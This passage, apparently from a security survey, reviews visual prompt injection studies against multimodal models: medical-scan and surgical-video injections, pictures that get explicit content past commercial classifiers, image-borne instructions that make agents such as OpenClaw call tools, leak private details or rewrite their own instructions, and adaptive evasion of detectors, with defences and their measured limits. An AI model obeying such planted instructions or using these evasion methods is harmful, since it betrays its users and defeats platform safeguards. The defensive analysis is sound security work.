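The team used pictures from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers: three each of liver CT scans, liver MRI scans, liver ultrasound scans, melanoma photographs, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. Each model had to describe the picture by filling in a template. The attack was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placed in the typed prompt, in the picture itself, or in another picture shown just before it. The table combines the results for all three placements.

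| Model | Cancers missed without an injection | Cancers missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Developers have since replaced all these models, and even without an injection, they missed too many cancers to diagnose patients on their own. The increases in miss rates with an injection are still too large and consistent to be chance. However, the study repeatedly used the same 18 pictures, so it provides little evidence of how the effect varies between patients. Every picture showed cancer, so the study could not test whether an injection would also cause false alarms.

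The text's visibility made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3 missed 69% of cancers when the text was prominent and 14% when it was faint. It missed 35% with no injection, so the faint text apparently had no effect, and the gap between 14% and 35% gives an idea of how much the results fluctuate. Claude 3.5 missed 33% with faint text, about twice its normal rate.

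Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences. The first, a prompt that told the model to behave ethically, reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 scenarios but did not help the other three models. The second was another copy of the same model that checked the picture for malicious content and could correct the original answer. It was not effective for those three models either, even combined with the prompt. A second copy has the same weaknesses as the first and processes the same injected words.

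Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, that injected text can also cause false alarms. They tested models on 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy, using eight kinds of task, including detecting bleeding and finding needles left in the body. These models are also out of date, although newer than most of those in the cancer study.

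| Model | Accuracy without an injection | With text throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |

Text that appeared only briefly did less damage. At the start of the clip, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 71%.

A separate test on bleeding used overlaid text that gave the models a false finding rather than a command. Text stating that there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ten clips with bleeding from 100% to 77%. Text stating that there was bleeding reduced its accuracy on ten clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%, and Qwen's from 70% to 3%.

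The researchers also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before reaching a verdict. With the false text, the models made mistakes in these steps too. The paper concludes that the text disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final answer. That is possible, but a model might also write observations to match a false statement it has already accepted.

The two studies assume different attackers. To alter a surgical video during an operation, someone would have to intercept the connection between the camera system and the model, or compromise the equipment. A scan from an outside clinic is closer to an ordinary upload, because whoever prepares or transmits the file can add text before the hospital receives it. Neither study tested manipulated pictures in a working hospital, where a doctor would normally examine them too.

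### When someone else's assistant obeys

In Ghostcommit, the maintainer who accepts the picture may not be the developer whose agent later follows its instructions, and each relies on a check that the other may not have made. The maintainer sees a small change that does nothing when it arrives, while the developer sees a routine request and has no particular reason to inspect a conventions file that colleagues have already approved.

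Delay does not always help an attacker: in the cancer study, an instruction in the preceding picture was less harmful overall than one in the picture under examination. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards may have been more likely to catch the instruction once the model had written it out. Ghostcommit avoids this problem because the conventions file brings the picture back into the agent's context whenever the agent starts a relevant task, however long ago the maintainer merged it.

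An altered picture can also stay inactive until later in a conversation. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes pictures that an attacker posts online and an unsuspecting user later gives to a model. The model produces the attacker's chosen answer only when the user enters a particular kind of prompt, possibly several turns later. A platform that tested such a picture with one standard question could get a normal answer and accept the picture.

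A check at upload can also go out of date before an assistant opens the picture. A company might accept a picture when its assistant can only describe images, then connect that assistant to email or payment systems a year later. An instruction hidden in the picture could then do much more harm. In the calendar-data demonstration, the attack and the leak happened in one session, so the risk depended on the user's permissions at that moment. The risk from a stored picture depends on the permissions of every assistant that might open it in future.

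The three defences Malwarebytes recommends are inspecting attachments, restricting agents' access to secrets, and monitoring attempts to read those secrets. The last two are better suited to delayed attacks because they apply when the agent acts, so they can still work after a reviewer has missed the picture.

A stored picture also gives defenders more than one chance to find it. Suppose that each time an assistant reads the file, it obeys with probability s, and that with probability d it instead raises a warning that leads someone to remove the file. If the readings are independent, the chance that an assistant obeys before anyone removes the file is

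s / (s + d)

In a study of injected web pages by Khodayari and colleagues, closed commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials and pointed it out in 25.1%. At those rates, if every warning led to the file's removal, the chance that an assistant would obey before then would be 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.251), or about 2%. If only one warning in ten led to removal, the chance would be about 19%. With no warnings and no other way of finding the file, some assistant would eventually obey. The rates come from crude text on web pages, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much the risk depends on whether warnings lead to removal.

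When an agent refuses an instruction planted in a picture, the developer may carry on with the task and leave the picture in place, where a colleague's less careful tool could follow the instruction. A refusal protects the whole team only if it is reported to someone who can delete the file and find out who added it. A repository's history normally shows who added a file, but a hospital that copied a scan from a disc may have more trouble finding out who handled the picture before it arrived.

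## Which upload pipelines are most exposed and which defences help

The same image can be harmless in one pipeline and damaging in another, depending on who checks the model's answer and what the surrounding software does with it. The table compares the eight cases, with code repositories and medical scans on separate rows. The column on what an attacker would need to try again gives estimates based on how each system works, because the studies did not measure this.

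| Case | Who can submit a picture | Do people see what the model sees? | Is the model's answer final? | Private data and tools | Cost of another try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a photograph | Any user | Not if the text is faint | Depends on the platform | None for a moderation model | Low | Laboratory (captions and answers, not verdicts) |
| Smuggled message | Any user | No, people see more | Usually, until someone reports the post | None | Low | Laboratory, plus pictures from a working moderation pipeline |
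| Altered picture | Any user | No | Often for a filter, less so for advice | Usually none | Very low, using a public model | Deployed products, tested by researchers |
| Hidden text on a scam page | Any advertiser (a web page, not a picture) | No | Unknown | Unknown | Low | Field, with no confirmed success |
| Picture that changes when resized | Anyone whose picture a user uploads | No | Yes, with automatic approval | Calendar and email | Low, on the attacker's own account | Deployed products, tested by researchers |
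| Post seen by a computer-using agent | Anyone who can post | Not the altered pixels | Yes, software carries it out | Possibly the whole computer | Very low, with a copy of the model | Laboratory |
| Product photograph | Any merchant | Not the altered pixels | Only if the agent buys without asking | Payment details, if it can buy | Low | Laboratory |
| Picture in a code repository | Anyone, if a maintainer accepts it | Only if they open the file | Often, if nobody reviews the agent's code | Passwords and access keys, and the ability to write code | Low in private, higher in the real repository | Deployed tools, tested by researchers |
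| Medical scan | Another clinic, or anyone who handles the file | Not if the text is faint | No, a doctor normally decides | Patient data, but no tools in the tests | High | Laboratory |

Only two rows, the scam page and the smuggled messages, include anything that people outside research did. The other rows show what attackers could do, but not how often they do it.

### Exposure by the attacker's aim

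Platforms that let anyone upload pictures and rely on a model to catch banned ones are the most exposed to filter evasion, because attackers can use either hidden messages or altered pixels to get past the model.

Zhang and colleagues, the ETH Zurich team that studied authority laundering, got explicit pictures past two commercial classifiers. They started with ten pictures that both services had flagged with an average confidence above 98%, and made 100 altered versions that looked like toys to a model. Both services classed the altered versions as neutral with an average confidence above 90%, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to staff would probably have missed most of them. Three image generators that had refused to redraw the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions.

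Changing a verdict in a chosen direction is harder. Shopping assistants and automated reviewers of listings and advertisements are the most exposed to it, because sellers supply the pictures and profit directly from the answer. The evidence is stronger for shopping assistants, since researchers have measured how often an altered picture changes the assistant's choice. Medical models also made large errors, but a doctor normally looks at the same scan.

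An attacker who wants someone else's post removed usually doesn't control its picture, but may still control other text that the model receives, such as the comments that KuaiMod considers.

Data extraction is mainly a risk for agents, because a moderation model that only returns a verdict can misjudge a picture but can't email anyone's data. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk on recent commercial models. In each of 100 tasks, a user asked an ordinary question about a document, and the attacker controlled only the picture of that document. The team added one line of text to the picture and refined the wording with up to 1,600 queries per task. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the tool the attacker had chosen, with exactly the right details.

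The attack succeeded in 47% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the added line was easy to see. When the line's background nearly matched the page, the success rate fell to zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude but only to 77% for Gemini.

Chen and colleagues also tried Ding and colleagues' combination of faint text and altered pixels. In earlier caption tests, it had made GPT-4o produce a sentence similar to the attacker's chosen one for 74% of pictures, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it triggered the exact tool call in at most 10% of tasks on any model. High success rates in caption tests are therefore a poor guide to how likely a picture is to make an agent act.

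In a second test, the model's standing instructions contained private details about the user and told it not to reveal them. The attack extracted the chosen detail in 90% to 99% of tasks on the three commercial models. These details appeared in the model's answer, so the attacker would get them only by reading that answer or having the model send it somewhere.

A public chat channel meets that condition. OpenClaw is an agent that people can connect to Discord, a chat service, where strangers can send it text and pictures. In a simulation of this setup, Chen and colleagues tried to make the agent overwrite the files containing its own standing instructions. Text alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini. Adding a picture raised the rates to 90% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini. The team then sent one picture and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, which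 changed its instructions and later ran a program from the attacker.

The OpenClaw setup accepts pictures from strangers, has powerful tools, and keeps instructions between sessions. This makes it more exposed to data extraction than any of the moderation pipelines, even though far fewer people send it pictures.

### Cleaning the picture and reading its text

Platforms already resize and compress uploads, so they can add protection at these steps with little extra effort. A resizer that uses every pixel removes most of the danger from pictures that exploit skipped pixels, but it does little against text that is legible at full size. Chen and colleagues tested several simple defences against pictures they had prepared for undefended models. The table shows the share of tasks in which the attack still triggered the tool.

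| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat the picture as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text without suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
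| Full OCR text, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the image resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left more than half the tasks exposed on Gemini. Each model was tested on 100 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Giving the model the full OCR text with a label worked better than filtering out suspicious passages. The model still received the original picture in every OCR test, so the filter removed the instruction from the transcript but not from the model's input. The label may have helped because it showed how to treat words the model would read anyway.

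These attackers had not adapted to the defences, so the rates probably overstate how well the defences work. The tests also did not measure how well the models answered users' real questions with the defences in place. Every OCR defence needed a call to a second model.

Adding random noise to images as a defence can make a model much less accurate. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) describes pixel changes that people can add to their own pictures so that a model refuses to analyse them. Noise reduced the refusal rate from over 90% to almost zero, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to about 80%.

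A platform could instead base its decision on the original picture and use a noisy copy as a check, sending the picture to staff when the two answers differ. A fall of 12 percentage points in accuracy means noise changed at least 12% of the answers. If moderation verdicts reacted the same way, the check would flag at least 120,000 of every million ordinary uploads. Lighter noise would cause fewer false alarms but might leave more attacks intact.

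Some altered pictures also remain misleading after ordinary handling. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of any picture they altered is enough to mislead reverse image search.

OCR can't detect instructions made of small pictures, like a rebus puzzle, because they contain no words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates such instructions but gives no success rates, so how often they work is unclear. NVIDIA recommends putting more effort into checking a model's actions before it takes them.

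### Adding an independent detector

If two filters each stopped 95% of attacks and failed independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, would pass both. If they failed on the same pictures, 5% would pass. The altered explicit pictures fooled both commercial services, although they had been calculated using only public encoders. A second classifier from another company may therefore add much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

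Combining different kinds of check is more promising than adding another classifier, because detectors for human-readable text, fingerprint matching and picture classifiers fail for more varied reasons than several classifiers do. Each check also adds its own false positives.

Detectors trained to find injections can seem effective until an attacker learns how they work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) showed this with pop-ups on web pages. The University of Utah team used familiar notices, such as a request to sign in, whose button led to an attacker's page or download. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the file before a defence intervened.

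The detector SnapGuard checks screenshots for unusual visual patterns and command-like phrases. With SnapGuard in place, fixed pop-ups succeeded against browser agents 15.9% of the time. The success rate rose to 80.6% when an automated attacker could test up to ten versions of each page and read the detector's reports.

The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across all the defences. Adaptation explains only part of that figure, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time without any defence, and most of the defences barely affected them. The screenshots did not show where a button led, so a detector that received only the screenshot lacked the most useful clue.

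The team also retrained another detector, WARD, on the attack pages. This cut the attacks' success rate from 87% to zero against browser agents and from 91.5% to zero against agents that work only from screenshots. But the retrained detector wrongly flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for browser agents and 39% for screenshot-only agents, up from about 1%. The 87% and 91.5% rates are for fixed attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the retrained WARD would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

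These agents ran on a small open model, and a platform would not normally give strangers its detector's reports, so the exact rates don't apply to photographs on a social network. The rise from 15.9% to 80.6% is still a good reason to distrust a detector tested only on a fixed set of attacks.

### Training the model

Many models already follow instructions in pictures less readily than typed ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one written in a picture. Each model could follow either instruction when it appeared alone. When both appeared together, the models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the picture.

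The researchers attribute this preference to instruction-following training, which relies mostly on text. Typed injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B 2.4% of the time before that training and 69.0% after it. When the same injections were in an image, the success rate rose only from 0% to 4.8%.

Training can also remove this protection. When the team trained three models on harmless instructions written in pictures, attacks using injected pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. A company that trains its model to work from screenshots may therefore weaken the protection even if none of its training examples are malicious.

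Zhang and colleagues used the preference as a defence by converting untrusted text into an image before the model received it. They tested it with automated attackers and seven experts, who spent 144 hours trying to bypass it. On a set of banking tasks, they counted a case as compromised if any attack succeeded. The share of compromised cases fell from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

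In the team's measurements, the conversion at most doubled running costs. It hardly affected performance on customer-service tasks, but two of three models solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer programming tasks, where one misread character can ruin an edit.

The defence can't protect a platform from instructions in an uploaded picture, because they are already in the form the defence would put them in. It might help with other text that uploaders control, such as the titles and profile text in ByteDance's moderation prompts, but the study did not test this.

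The same preference makes OCR a potential weakness, because copying words from a photograph into the prompt can put an instruction that models tend to ignore into a form they tend to obey. In Chen and colleagues' tests, labelling the copied text as untrusted seems to have outweighed this effect. Pipelines that add OCR text without such a label lack that protection.

None of this training stops a model from mistaking a banned picture for a toy.

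### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A system can give the job of reading pictures to one model and the use of tools to another. The reading model returns one answer from a fixed list, and the model with tools never receives the picture. If the list has N options, the answer carries at most

log₂ N bits

A choice among eight product categories carries 3 bits, which is too little to encode an email address or a command. The separation therefore protects data, but an attacker can still make the first model choose the wrong category.

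This arrangement suits moderation and sorting listings, but not an assistant that has to describe a chart and email the description, because a free-form description could carry a hidden instruction to the second model. Zhang and colleagues note that designs which control the flow of data can give stronger guarantees than filters, sometimes with mathematical proof, but take more work to build.

Another defence checks each action against the user's request. The Utah study included such a guard, DeAction, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 74.1% of the time against browser agents and 88.3% of the time against agents that worked from screenshots. On harmless pages, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser runs and 5 of 60 screenshot runs.

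This was a weak version of the idea because the guard received the same screenshot as the agent and ran on the same small model, so one pop-up could mislead both. A guard that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, as Aichberger and colleagues suggested, would avoid that problem. It would also need the address behind each button, since a click on "continue" looks harmless without it.

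Asking the user to confirm an action is slower but doesn't require another model to recognise the attack. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google combines confirmation with fixed rules about web addresses and sequences of tools. A rule could, for example, stop an assistant from sending email immediately after reading a stranger's picture. When a new attack appears, Google's staff can change these rules through a central configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

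Developers also have to choose which actions require confirmation. In the OpenClaw attack, the first harmful action was a change to the agent's own instruction files. A system that asked for confirmation only before purchases and outgoing messages would have allowed it. The confirmation request would also need to go directly to the agent's owner rather than in the chat channel, where the attacker was present and could have answered it.

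Neither Gavish nor Trail of Bits reports how often users approve a harmful request out of habit, so the benefit of confirmation is hard to quantify. NVIDIA also recommends rollback, the ability to undo what an agent did. This could restore an instruction file, but it can't recover a password the agent has already sent.

### Human review, appeals and proof of origin

Human reviewers are good at catching attacks that deceive only models. They can usually read a slogan disguised to get past a filter, and they will recognise an explicit picture that a classifier mislabelled as a toy. Hidden instructions are harder for them to find without the copy of the image and the transcript that the model used.

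Human review works only if the picture reaches a reviewer. Appeals correct wrongful removals but do almost nothing about missed content, because an uploader whose banned picture has passed the filter has no reason to appeal. To find those pictures, a platform relies on random checks and on reports from users, who have already seen the picture by the time they report it.

More sensitive filters send more pictures to staff but can overwhelm them. In the fine-tuning example, there were tens of thousands of extra false flags per million uploads. A platform could reserve human review for decisions with larger consequences, such as approving an advertiser or closing an account, but this would leave ordinary posts more exposed.

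Cryptographic proof of origin could help a platform detect whether a picture's pixels have changed since it was taken. Zhang and colleagues mention checks that tie a picture to the device that captured it, such as a phone camera. They call this a hypothetical solution and did not test it.

Such a check could expose altered pixels and images designed to change when resized. It would not stop someone from photographing a printed instruction, because the camera would certify the photograph as genuine. A platform also could not reject every image that lacks proof, because many harmless uploads are screenshots, drawings or edited photographs. It might require proof where people normally upload original photographs, such as in insurance claims or listings for used goods, but the check would still have to accept ordinary cropping and compression.

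### Repeated attempts

A defence that stops 95% of attempts sounds strong, but an attacker needs only one success. If every try has the same independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After 59 tries it is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent of each other. If a defence always fails for one picture in 20 and never fails for the others, an attacker who picks a picture at random has a 5% chance of success, and submitting the same picture 20 times doesn't raise that chance. More generally, an attacker gains little by repeating an idea that doesn't work on the model.

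Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their initial wording succeeded in 4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, and the full search raised this to 47%, so all 1,600 queries failed in more than half the tasks.

Each failed attempt may also show attackers what to change. In the Utah study, ten versions of a pop-up were enough to defeat SnapGuard most of the time, because the attacker could read its reports. A platform reveals less if it tells uploaders only that it has removed a picture, but this gives honest users less help in correcting a mistake. The platform may therefore prefer to explain which rule the picture broke without revealing scores or detector output.

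Rate limits reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. In the example with independent tries, allowing five instead of 20 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 23%. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of major software risks, recommends limiting how many requests one source can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's main concern here is the cost of excessive use, but the same limits slow an attacker's search. A typical successful search against Claude Opus 4.7 needed roughly 500 queries, which would take about 25 days at 20 uploads a day.

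An attacker with 25 accounts could finish in one day, so the platform also has to link accounts that belong to the same person. Limits help even less if the attacker can practise through a model's API or a private social media account, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

Image attacks succeed less often when they are tuned on a different model from the one they target. Images that Chen and colleagues tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5, compared with 47% for images tuned on GPT-5.5 itself. On Gemini, the corresponding rates were 39% and 85%. A platform therefore gains some protection if outsiders can't query its exact model and prompt, but a determined attacker can find promising images using other models and save their limited attempts on the platform for those.

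### Design around the weakness, or train it away?

OWASP's list for language-model applications, published in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, quotes advice to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled." Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go.

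The history of adversarial perturbations supports this view. Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers evaded ten detection methods in a 2017 study, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and all 13 defences in a 2020 study. The methods that have survived such tests have other drawbacks. Training on altered pictures, for example, lowers accuracy on normal ones and gets harder as models grow. Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable to basic attacks in the near future.

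Developers of commercial models report progress against written injections. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much lower attack success rates for their newer models. Google uses staff, automated tools and outside researchers to look for new attacks, then generates variations of them to retrain its filters and Gemini. Gavish reports that this has reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient in routine use.

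Gavish gives no rates, although Google could produce them from the simulated attacks it runs on Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. If Google published those results separately for pictures and text, readers could see how much the training contributes and whether it helps with uploads.

Google's Gavish writes that a company cannot "solve" indirect prompt injection and move on, and Google Workspace uses fixed rules as well as a model trained to be more resistant. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a developer can rely on the model, and how much freedom to give it as attack success rates fall.

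Incident records don't settle which upload pipelines are most exposed or which defences help. OWASP examined 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Invicti. On those incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten, but it ranked first because practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the score.

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because criminals rarely use the method or because victims don't recognise it. A hidden instruction that changes one moderation verdict would be especially easy to miss.

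Developers usually report a model's average performance over many attacks, while those who design around the weakness care whether a persistent attacker will succeed at least once. A model whose average improves greatly can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

For a moderation model, the average success rate of attacks matters a great deal, because the harm depends largely on how many banned pictures get through, and halving the rate roughly halves that number. But an agent with access to a company's email may expose everything in a single failure. If the attacker's chance of success on each independent attempt falls from 5% to 2.5%, the attack takes 40 tries on average instead of 20, which may add only an afternoon's work. Restricting what the agent can read and send reduces the loss however many tries the attacker makes.
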